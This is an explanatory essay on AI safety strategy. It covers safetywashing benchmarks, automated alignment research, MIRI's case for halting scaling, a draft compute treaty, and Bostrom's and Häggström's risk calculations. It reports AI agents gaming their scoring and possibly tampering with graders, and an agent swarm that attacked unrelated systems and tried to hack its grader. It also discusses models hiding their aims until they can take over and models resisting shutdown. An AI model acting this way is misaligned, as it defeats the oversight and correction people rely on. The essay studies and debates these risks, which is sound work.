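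Researchers can also withhold results. In 2018 MIRI began keeping its new research private unless it explicitly decided to publish. In 2023 alignment researchers debated whether interpretability needed similar caution, since someone who understands why a model works may see how to build a better one. Few wanted to stop the research, and some proposed judging each result separately. One suggestion was to hold back any idea that developers would have to discover to build advanced AI, and to work on it openly once someone else had published it. Here the replaceability argument supports holding back, because if others will find the idea anyway, safety researchers lose little by letting them find it first.

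Both remedies require people to predict side effects, which is hard to do by intuition. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) instead used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks (standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics). They gave each model a capability score, using the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

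| What the safety benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used to study oversight of AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | TAP | −42.8% |
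| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biology) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability, so a company could train a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". They recommended that people who create safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability, and that researchers concentrate on problems that scaling alone will not solve.

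These correlations show whether more capable models score better on safety tests, but they don't answer the question RLHF raised, which is whether a particular piece of safety research makes models more capable. Answering it would require training the same model with and without the new method and comparing the two, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Even that comparison would miss effects that work through investment and public attention. But Ren and colleagues found that one common measure of alignment, whether people like a model's answers, is hard to tell apart from capability, and RLHF trains models to do well on that measure.

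### What caution costs

Some alignment researchers think their colleagues worry too much about the side effects of their research. They argue that sharing results freely speeds up progress, and that a withheld result may be one that somebody else needed. In their view, people also tend to fear causing harm more than they value preventing it, and so give more weight to a remote chance that a paper will bring dangerous AI closer than to an equally remote chance that it will help.

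Capability side effects can even be an advantage, because a safety method only helps if developers use it. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that developers may not adopt a method that makes their models worse. RLHF spread quickly because it made models better products. Most people in the field seem to accept some risk of side effects. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, of whom about 70 percent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. However, these researchers have an interest in the answer, since their own work may have such effects.

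The cautious side replies that more time improves safety because it allows for more research and better laws. Research that greatly improves safety and speeds up AI progress by only a few hours is worth doing, but somebody has to estimate both effects. It would make sense to ignore side effects only if faster AI progress did no harm.

### Automating alignment research

Safety research still overlaps with capabilities research. *What just happened?*, an essay on the past decade of alignment research, argues that alignment researchers helped the three leading AI companies push toward AGI "under the banner of safety", and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an overview openly based on intuition, notes that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, but not by enough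 to match the higher stakes. AI systems have also begun to do alignment research themselves, and it is unclear whether they will advance capabilities more than alignment.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. For each failure, five agents read the existing research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Their best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had not been told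 about and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Together they proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, starting the agents from a human idea did not help, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

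In another test, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some training relevant to alignment, but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, while the version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. Chen and colleagues caution that the score covers only the ten failures they studied.

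They also checked for side effects. They rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but did not reject methods for raising those scores. This is a reasonable way to avoid an alignment tax, but it would not stop another alignment method that, like RLHF, makes models more capable. A company could probably also use much the same system to make models more powerful by replacing the safety benchmarks with capability benchmarks.

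The method might work even better for capabilities research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, so they can train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to interpret indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks could measure, which made their work unusually similar to capabilities research. They worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability as the remaining failures become harder to measure.

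Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, fear that automation could also produce convincing but false evidence of safety, even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI agents may also make errors that no person would think to look for, such as giving a deception test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Because copies of one model share the same blind spots, a hundred of their studies may provide much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such errors, but here an error might go unnoticed until a dangerous model is already in use.

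Cheating is an easier problem for now. Chen and colleagues caught it in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly when an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could tamper with the scoring.

A company could keep such agents on safety work by restricting what it lets them do. Anthropic plans a modest restriction, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. But safety work can itself advance capabilities, and restricting agents' tasks does not prevent that. To make automated alignment research trustworthy, Bowkis and colleagues want to train agents to do well at tasks that people cannot reliably judge. Agents with that skill would be valuable in almost any research, including research on building more powerful AI.

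## The proposal to abandon the current way of building AI

If safety research keeps making AI more capable, one response is to stop building AI this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will lose control of it, and that it will kill everyone. Other alignment researchers also take the danger seriously, but they expect companies to keep scaling, so they want to learn how to make that kind of AI safe.

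### The case against the scaling paradigm

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that developers have very little control over what a model is trying to do because they grow models instead of designing them. They can reward good behavior, but they have no way to give a model a particular goal or to check that it has that goal.

MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected our ancestors purely for leaving descendants. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once led them to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. A model might likewise pick up goals that match its developers' wishes during training but no longer do once it has more options.

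MIRI argues that better tools for reading a model's internals would not solve this, because the same mechanisms make a model both useful and dangerous. For example, the persistence that helps a model get around a software bug could also help it get around a person trying to switch it off. If developers train a model to stop having the dangerous thoughts they can detect, it may learn to have them in a form they cannot detect.

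The problem Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize most is that researchers can test their methods only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but the methods have to work afterward. They compare this to testing whether a co-worker named Bob would be a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. The test would reveal little, because Bob would know that the townspeople could still throw him out. An AI that wanted power would have the same reason to behave well until it could take over.

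Engineers in other fields sometimes succeed under conditions they could not fully test, but they understand what they have built. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three crew members during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers knew every component, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon did so. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer typically retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding the cause.

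In practice, Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for a very long halt more than for a change of method. They have no replacement ready to build, and they do not want to return to the hand-written rules of early AI, which they consider misguided. Yudkowsky does not expect a clever theory to be enough either. He thinks humanity should stop and find ways to make people more intelligent before it tries again.

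### The case for working on the systems people will build

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, considered the possibility that companies would reach AGI with existing techniques and much more computing power, without any new insight into how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI and put its probability at more than 10 percent. He thought it should be the main focus of alignment research, because researchers already knew roughly what such a system would look like and could start at once. Their work would also matter most if AGI came soon, and much of it would probably carry over to other designs.

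Researchers at MIRI thought prosaic AGI was impossible to align, but Christiano thought nobody had good reason to be confident of that. Proving it would require ruling out every solution that anyone might find. If MIRI was right, he wanted strong evidence, because he doubted that AI researchers would seriously consider another method without it.

Christiano's forecast has held up well, since companies did build today's frontier models mainly by scaling. But his argument is a reason to study such systems, not a reason to build ever larger ones. He wrote in 2016 that people could build prosaic AGI without learning how to align it. Having the system might make researchers several times more efficient, he wrote, but that would not be enough if they had no idea how to proceed. A company that scales in order to learn needs to make the stronger claim that researchers will learn important lessons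 from larger models before those models become lethal.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, defends the second half of that claim. He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can still learn from earlier failures. Researchers can deliberately create small examples of deception and see which methods detect or remove it. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as ability gradually rises, so no method would have to keep working across a leap from weak AI to superintelligence. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is, because developers choose what to reward. People carefully bred for friendliness would quite likely turn out friendly, in his view, although this might not hold at abilities far beyond ours.

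The alignment researcher Boaz Barak makes a related argument about accidents. He expects companies to release a long series of models, each slightly more capable and independent than the last. If these models were inclined to hide their aims and resist correction, he argues, people would see increasingly large failures long before any model could kill everyone. He thinks it very unlikely that all of the models would seem perfectly helpful until they could defeat humanity.

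One reply to Barak describes how that could happen if AIs can reliably hide their aims above a certain level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only AIs too weak to hide their aims, and would have to trust that their findings still held at the higher level. If a new training method made the signs of deception disappear, they would not know whether it had made the model honest or just better at hiding its deception.

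An incident in 2026, which Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, lends some support to both sides. He says a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. As Barak would predict, the failure came early and did little damage. It also helped persuade Amodei that developers must slow down. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, which would leave little time to find the cause and fix it.

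Early failures are useful only if developers respond to them. Barak admits that people might explain them away, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this is already happening. They recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in experiments, with little reaction. Christiano sees a commercial reason for this. Companies can probably sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late.

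Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts a recruit, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the company in the lead, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. This could spread good practices among companies that are scaling anyway, but it doesn't ensure that those practices will be good enough for superintelligence.

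A Lawfare review called the book's central thesis unproven, since nobody knows how hard alignment is or what will happen before the first superhuman AI. This is a fair criticism of the authors' confidence, but it doesn't show that scaling is safe. Developers who can't tell whether their methods will keep working have a reason to find out before scaling further, provided they can do so by studying the models they already have.

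### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter would have given researchers little to study, because models could not yet act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception, cheating or hacking. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

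In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list behavior that researchers could investigate now. Nobody can fully explain why an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users, or why models flatter people into delusions, cheat and try to hide it, or resist shutdown in experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers to study existing models until they understand all of these warning signs.

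Amodei and his critics could both be right. Researchers may have needed stronger models in 2023, and the models they have now may give them enough to study for decades. In 2023 a company could say that it had to train larger models to see how AI deceives people. If it already has more examples of deception than it can study, it would need another reason to train its next model, such as medical benefits or the threat from rivals.

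Researchers have plenty to study in current models, but some failures may appear only in stronger ones, just as some of today's failures were absent from the models of 2023. That could eventually justify building a stronger model, though not a new frontier model every few months. Researchers would first need to learn what they could from current models and name an important question that only a larger model would answer. Without these conditions, companies can use the same argument indefinitely, because each generation of models makes the last one look primitive.

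During the debate over Barak's argument, one participant proposed another test, which would require developers to bring known failures close to zero before they advanced the frontier. Passing would at least show that their methods work on the easier cases. Another participant objected that falling failure rates would feel like progress even if developers had only suppressed the symptoms. The test would therefore be more convincing if developers also had to explain why the failures had stopped.

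Stronger models might also help by doing the research themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, answer that early AGI systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous if misaligned. Before solving alignment, developers would also need to trust these systems or get useful work out of ones they did not trust. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on automated research, but a weaker reason to avoid using existing models, since Anthropic's agents have already reduced several known failures.

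Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading developer that accepted all this could act on it without closing. It could stop its frontier training runs, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else paused. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with help from AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

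### Designs that might replace it

The best-known alternative is the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed with colleagues in 2025. A Scientist AI would be built only to understand the world, not to pursue goals as an AI agent does. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give the probability of each answer. The system could help human scientists. It could also act as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

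A system without goals would have no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off. But people could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer. Yudkowsky objects more broadly that any AI able to do alignment research better than people is dangerous because that work is so powerful, no matter how the system does it.

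The 2025 proposal was a research plan, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue it. The training methods behind it had worked on much smaller problems, such as suggesting molecules for chemists to test. When the proposal appeared, nobody had built a Scientist AI that could do the work of a frontier model, and in late 2026 the strongest models were still agents.

Another group, led by David Dalrymple and also including Bengio, proposed in 2024 that developers prove an AI system safe before using it. The developers would need a mathematical model of how the system affects the world and a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. A separate program would then check a proof that the system stays within those limits.

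Engineers can already do this for small systems with a clearly defined task. In 2017 computer scientists proved several safety properties of experimental neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with about 300 artificial neurons. One difficulty with frontier models is that they are vastly larger. Another is that nobody knows how to write a rule against harming people that is as precise as a minimum distance between aircraft, or how to build a reliable mathematical model of the society in which a general-purpose AI would act. A proof is only as reliable as the rule and the model it uses, so the approach looks much more promising for software or power grids than for a general assistant.

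Narrow tools have achieved the most. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers at Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It was trained in much the same way as other neural networks, and nobody fully understands how it works. Society could therefore stop pursuing general ability but still use neural networks and keep many of the benefits of current methods. But each tool does only one kind of job. A protein predictor cannot plan a research program or run the experiments, the work Amodei hopes more general AI will speed up.

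Critics object that all of these alternatives are too slow or too weak to compete with scaling. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, one of Christiano's main differences with MIRI is that he cares more about making aligned AI that can compete with unaligned AI, while MIRI is more willing to settle for a system with very narrow abilities. Christiano's position is stronger as long as some developers keep scaling, because a safe system that nobody chooses to use will not protect anyone. If everyone stopped scaling, a safer design would only have to be useful, so these alternatives still need an agreement to stop scaling.

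### A draft treaty to stop scaling

Scher and his coauthors at MIRI published the text of such an agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, since most frontier developers are in those two countries, and would try to bring in every other state. The agreement would limit the number of calculations that anyone could use to train a model.

| Calculations used to train a model | Rule |
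|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

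To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Scher and colleagues propose tracing sales, monitoring electricity use, carrying out inspections and protecting whistleblowers. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the monitored chips, though controls built into the chips might later replace some inspections.

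The agreement would also prohibit some research, because research can make AI more capable without more computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculations needed to reach a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years a permitted training run could achieve what would now take about 240 times as many calculations. Progress is sometimes faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

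A limit on training alone would therefore slow progress without stopping it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is five years away if computing power and algorithms both keep improving at their current rates. If training runs stopped growing, better algorithms alone would still produce it in about 12 years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts revise the limits regularly, and lower them when a model reaches a known level of performance with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues would stop the research itself, while still allowing narrow, beneficial systems such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited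 work, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering.

The halt could last for decades. It might end once alignment researchers had solved problems for years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and a carefully monitored global project was ready to proceed. A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions at first. If those failed, other countries could take stronger action to disrupt its work.

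### Whether the enforcement would be too intrusive

Critics object that a state that tracks chips and questions researchers could use the same system to suppress its opponents or control who benefits from AI. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would create some of this risk, and that it would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead. They reply that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict publication of nuclear research. They also think the current path is more dangerous, because even if someone managed to build an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it.

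This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. If scaling will stall on its own, the world would accept new surveillance for little benefit. Monitoring large data centers also seems easier to defend than monitoring researchers, who may never have handled anything dangerous. But the ban on research would keep the rest of the surveillance narrow. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor those too or give up.

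The agreement may also have to be more intrusive the longer countries wait. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before anyone trained a model that was dangerous to run or that could substantially automate AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, an agreement reached now would probably need some of the controls Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

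Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and proposed reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. They estimated that a country would gain little by stopping alone. If the United States paused, they thought a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

### Stored-up computing power

A halt could also make later progress more sudden. If factories kept making chips while nobody trained larger models, the computing power available for training would grow. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that it doubled every year during a ten-year halt. A developer could afterward train a model with about a thousand times as much computing power as before, skipping the intermediate models that Christiano and Barak expect researchers to learn from. Christiano's defense of RLHF relied on a similar worry about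 an overhang.

Because the draft treaty would leave existing chips in use and allow companies to make more, a country that abandoned it could start a huge training run quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to intervene. They decided against dismantling them to keep the benefits of current AI, and rely instead on inspections and the threat of enforcement. Among other controls, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose limits on chip production, which would shrink the stockpile without closing existing data centers.

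When the halt ended, governments could also raise the training limits in small steps, so that researchers could examine each new level of capability before anyone went further. The objection is therefore weaker against a halt that ends as planned than against one that collapses, because nobody could then enforce the steps. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed halt might fail. They foresee that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might have to choose between trusting the agreement and racing to build superintelligence themselves.

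Even so, continued scaling does not guarantee the gradual progress this objection is meant to protect. If AI is already speeding up its own development, as Amodei reports, the capability gaps between successive models could grow even without a halt.

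## How much risk would be too much: two opposed calculations

A company that promises to stop if scaling becomes too dangerous needs some idea of how much danger is too much. Two writers who take the risk of extinction seriously have tried to work this out and reached very different answers. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, thinks AI companies are already taking risks that nobody has the right to take. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to wide attention, thinks people alive today could have good reason to accept even a high risk of extinction.

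### A taxi ride and a risky operation

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a drawbridge begins to rise ahead. The driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to release GPT-5. A new model does far more good than saving five minutes, but it might endanger eight billion lives instead of four. Nobody knows how likely a disaster is. Altman asked hardly anyone, whereas the driver asked his passengers. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman an even stronger duty to hold back.

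*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die before long without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

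### Building compared with never building

The same simple calculation explains both comparisons. Suppose people now alive have an average of L0 years left without advanced AI and L1 years if it succeeds, and that failure kills everyone at once. If the chance of failure is p, building gives them (1 − p) × L1 years on average. This beats never building as long as:

p < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy minus its median age. He sets L1 at 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people always had a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying. The break-even risk is then 97 percent. Even with a 90 percent chance that AI kills everyone, people would gain on average, because a 10 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 140 years, compared with 40 years without AI.

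The answer depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If AI only doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80, the break-even risk would be 50 percent. If it raised them to 60, a case Bostrom also considers, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. Taxi passengers with 40 years left who would gain five minutes should accept a risk of at most about one in four million, so the driver's offer is about 40,000 times too dangerous.

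Häggström and Bostrom are therefore partly answering different questions. Häggström asks whether a company may release its next model, and Bostrom asks whether humanity should ever build superintelligence. Suppose a new model would speed up medicine enough to add one month to everyone's life. By Bostrom's own method, the most risk worth taking for that model would be about 0.2 percent. A company can't justify the release by pointing to the value of superintelligence unless the release is a necessary step toward it.

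Risks also add up over many releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that everyone name their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2 percent, because he thinks humanity faces many other threats and AI might help with them. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each release separately, because if each carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Any limit has to cover the whole course of development, including what rival companies do.

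### Building now compared with waiting

A risk can be worth taking eventually but not yet. Suppose that a share m of people dies each year, and that a year of further safety research would cut the risk p by an amount d. The people who die during that year lose their chance of a much longer life. But AI would have killed some of them anyway, so the real cost of waiting is m × (1 − p). When the possible gain in life is very long, waiting another year is better if, roughly:

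d > m(1 − p)

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. If the risk from AI is 20 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.65 percentage points. For example, if waiting cut the risk to 19 percent, and people lived 1,400 years when AI went well, as Bostrom assumes, they would live about 1,126 years on average, compared with 1,120 if AI were built now.

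Someone could therefore accept a 97 percent risk if the only alternative were never building advanced AI, yet refuse a 20 percent risk today if waiting could reduce it. Bostrom compares this to a patient who badly needs an operation but may still do well to wait for a better surgeon.

How long a person should want to wait for superintelligence depends on their age, health and quality of life. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in the next year, so a one-year delay would be justified even if it cut the risk from AI by only 0.06 percentage points. For someone with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year, the delay would have to cut that risk by four points. Bostrom likewise concludes that people who are old, sick or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best wait for everyone.

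He also calculates how long it would be best to wait if research kept reducing the risk by a fixed fraction each year. The table shows his results when that fraction is a tenth, with one row added.

| What the calculation includes | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Also valuing benefits less the later they come, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
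| Also assuming life is twice as good if AI succeeds | None | 6.7 years |
| Also assuming extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Added: years of life only, with 0.8% of people dying each year | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |

The added row uses Bostrom's formula but corrects one of his simplifications. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes that 2.5 percent of them die every year, starting now. That would be 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number, so his model greatly overstates the harm of a short delay. With the actual death rate, the best wait for a 20 percent risk rises from eight months to almost 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it would still be years rather than months.

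How long to wait also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. By Bostrom's figures, if a 50 percent risk fell by 1 percent of its level each year, waiting would reduce it too little to be worthwhile, and people should build at once. If it fell by 90 percent a year, they should wait less than two years. Long waits make sense when progress is steady but slow. For a company acting alone, the benefit of waiting might be close to zero if its rivals went ahead and took the same risk.

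Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety to come after someone has built AGI but before it is widely used, because researchers could then examine the actual system. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. This agrees with the developers who say they must build to learn. But Bostrom chose the rates of progress in his model himself. In most of his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after AGI arrives, compared with 5 or 10 percent a year beforehand.

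The plan also requires that AGI be safe enough to study. Häggström points out that testing a model already means using it inside the company, where a sufficiently persuasive model might manipulate its testers. If he is right, some of the danger comes before Bostrom's pause begins. Bostrom notes that the leading developers have narrow leads, so any one of them would have little time to pause alone. He lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

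### How certain the benefits are

The 97 percent figure assumes that success would end aging for everyone. Suppose instead that success has only a 10 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves them with 40. They would get 176 years on average, and the break-even risk would fall to 77 percent. If the chance were 1 percent, the break-even risk would be 25 percent.

So even a remote chance of a very long life can seem to justify a large risk of immediate death. Many people would distrust a calculation that gives this result, and calculations on the other side raise similar doubts. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that number very seriously but does not base his argument on it, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

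People also don't value every year equally. Bostrom accepts that few would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. He allows for this with a formula from health economics in which each additional year is worth a little less than the one before. Applying it to the simple calculation lowers the break-even risk only from 97 to 93 percent, and from 50 to 40 percent if AI merely doubles people's remaining years.

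Someone who thinks about 70 years of life is enough would accept much less risk. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which he hopes superintelligence would relieve. He notes that even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study said they would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

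Success might also benefit only a few people. A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observes that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the average for everyone would still be about 40 years. Others object that death is not the worst possible outcome, since whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The simple calculation counts death as zero and cannot represent anything worse.

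Superintelligence is also not the only possible route to a longer life. If ordinary medicine or more limited AI slowed aging, people would have more to lose from a disaster, and fewer would die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this could greatly change his results. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious omission.

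### Counting future generations

Bostrom's paper deliberately considers only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and in earlier work he estimated that at least 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. If these future people count equally, Häggström calculates, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 10 billion expected deaths, compared with 8,000 if only people alive now count. Häggström has some sympathy for this argument but now considers it unnecessary, because the people in danger include everyone his readers love.

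Counting future generations changes the waiting calculation even more. If humanity's survival matters most, m becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, rather than the share of people who die each year. Suppose that chance is 0.1 percent and the risk from AI is 20 percent. Waiting another year would be worthwhile if it cut the AI risk by just 0.08 percentage points, about an eighth of the earlier figure. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that, from this point of view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

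Caring about the future can still justify some gambles, because humanity might also be destroyed while it waits. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks. This is a reason not to leave the decision to a few executives, who could gain centuries of life by deploying AGI early.

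In Bostrom's model, even modest concern for later generations greatly lengthens the best wait before launching AI. One commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. For a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19.

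In the LessWrong debate about *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic objected that, by this reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. A defender answered that most people do care mainly about the living, as falling birth rates and everyday politics suggest. Both can be partly right, because people who care more about their own families than about the distant future may still care whether humanity goes extinct.

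Bostrom replied that he would not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, and that he was examining one part of a complicated question. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that others may draw from his results. Bostrom states his paper's limits at the start and in the conclusions, but readers could still remember the comparison with surgery and forget that it depends on one moral view.

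### Risking other people's lives

Surgery also differs from superintelligence in that the patient chooses the operation and nobody else dies if it fails. Even if Bostrom's calculation were correct, it would show only that people had a reason to accept the risk, not that a company could take it for them.

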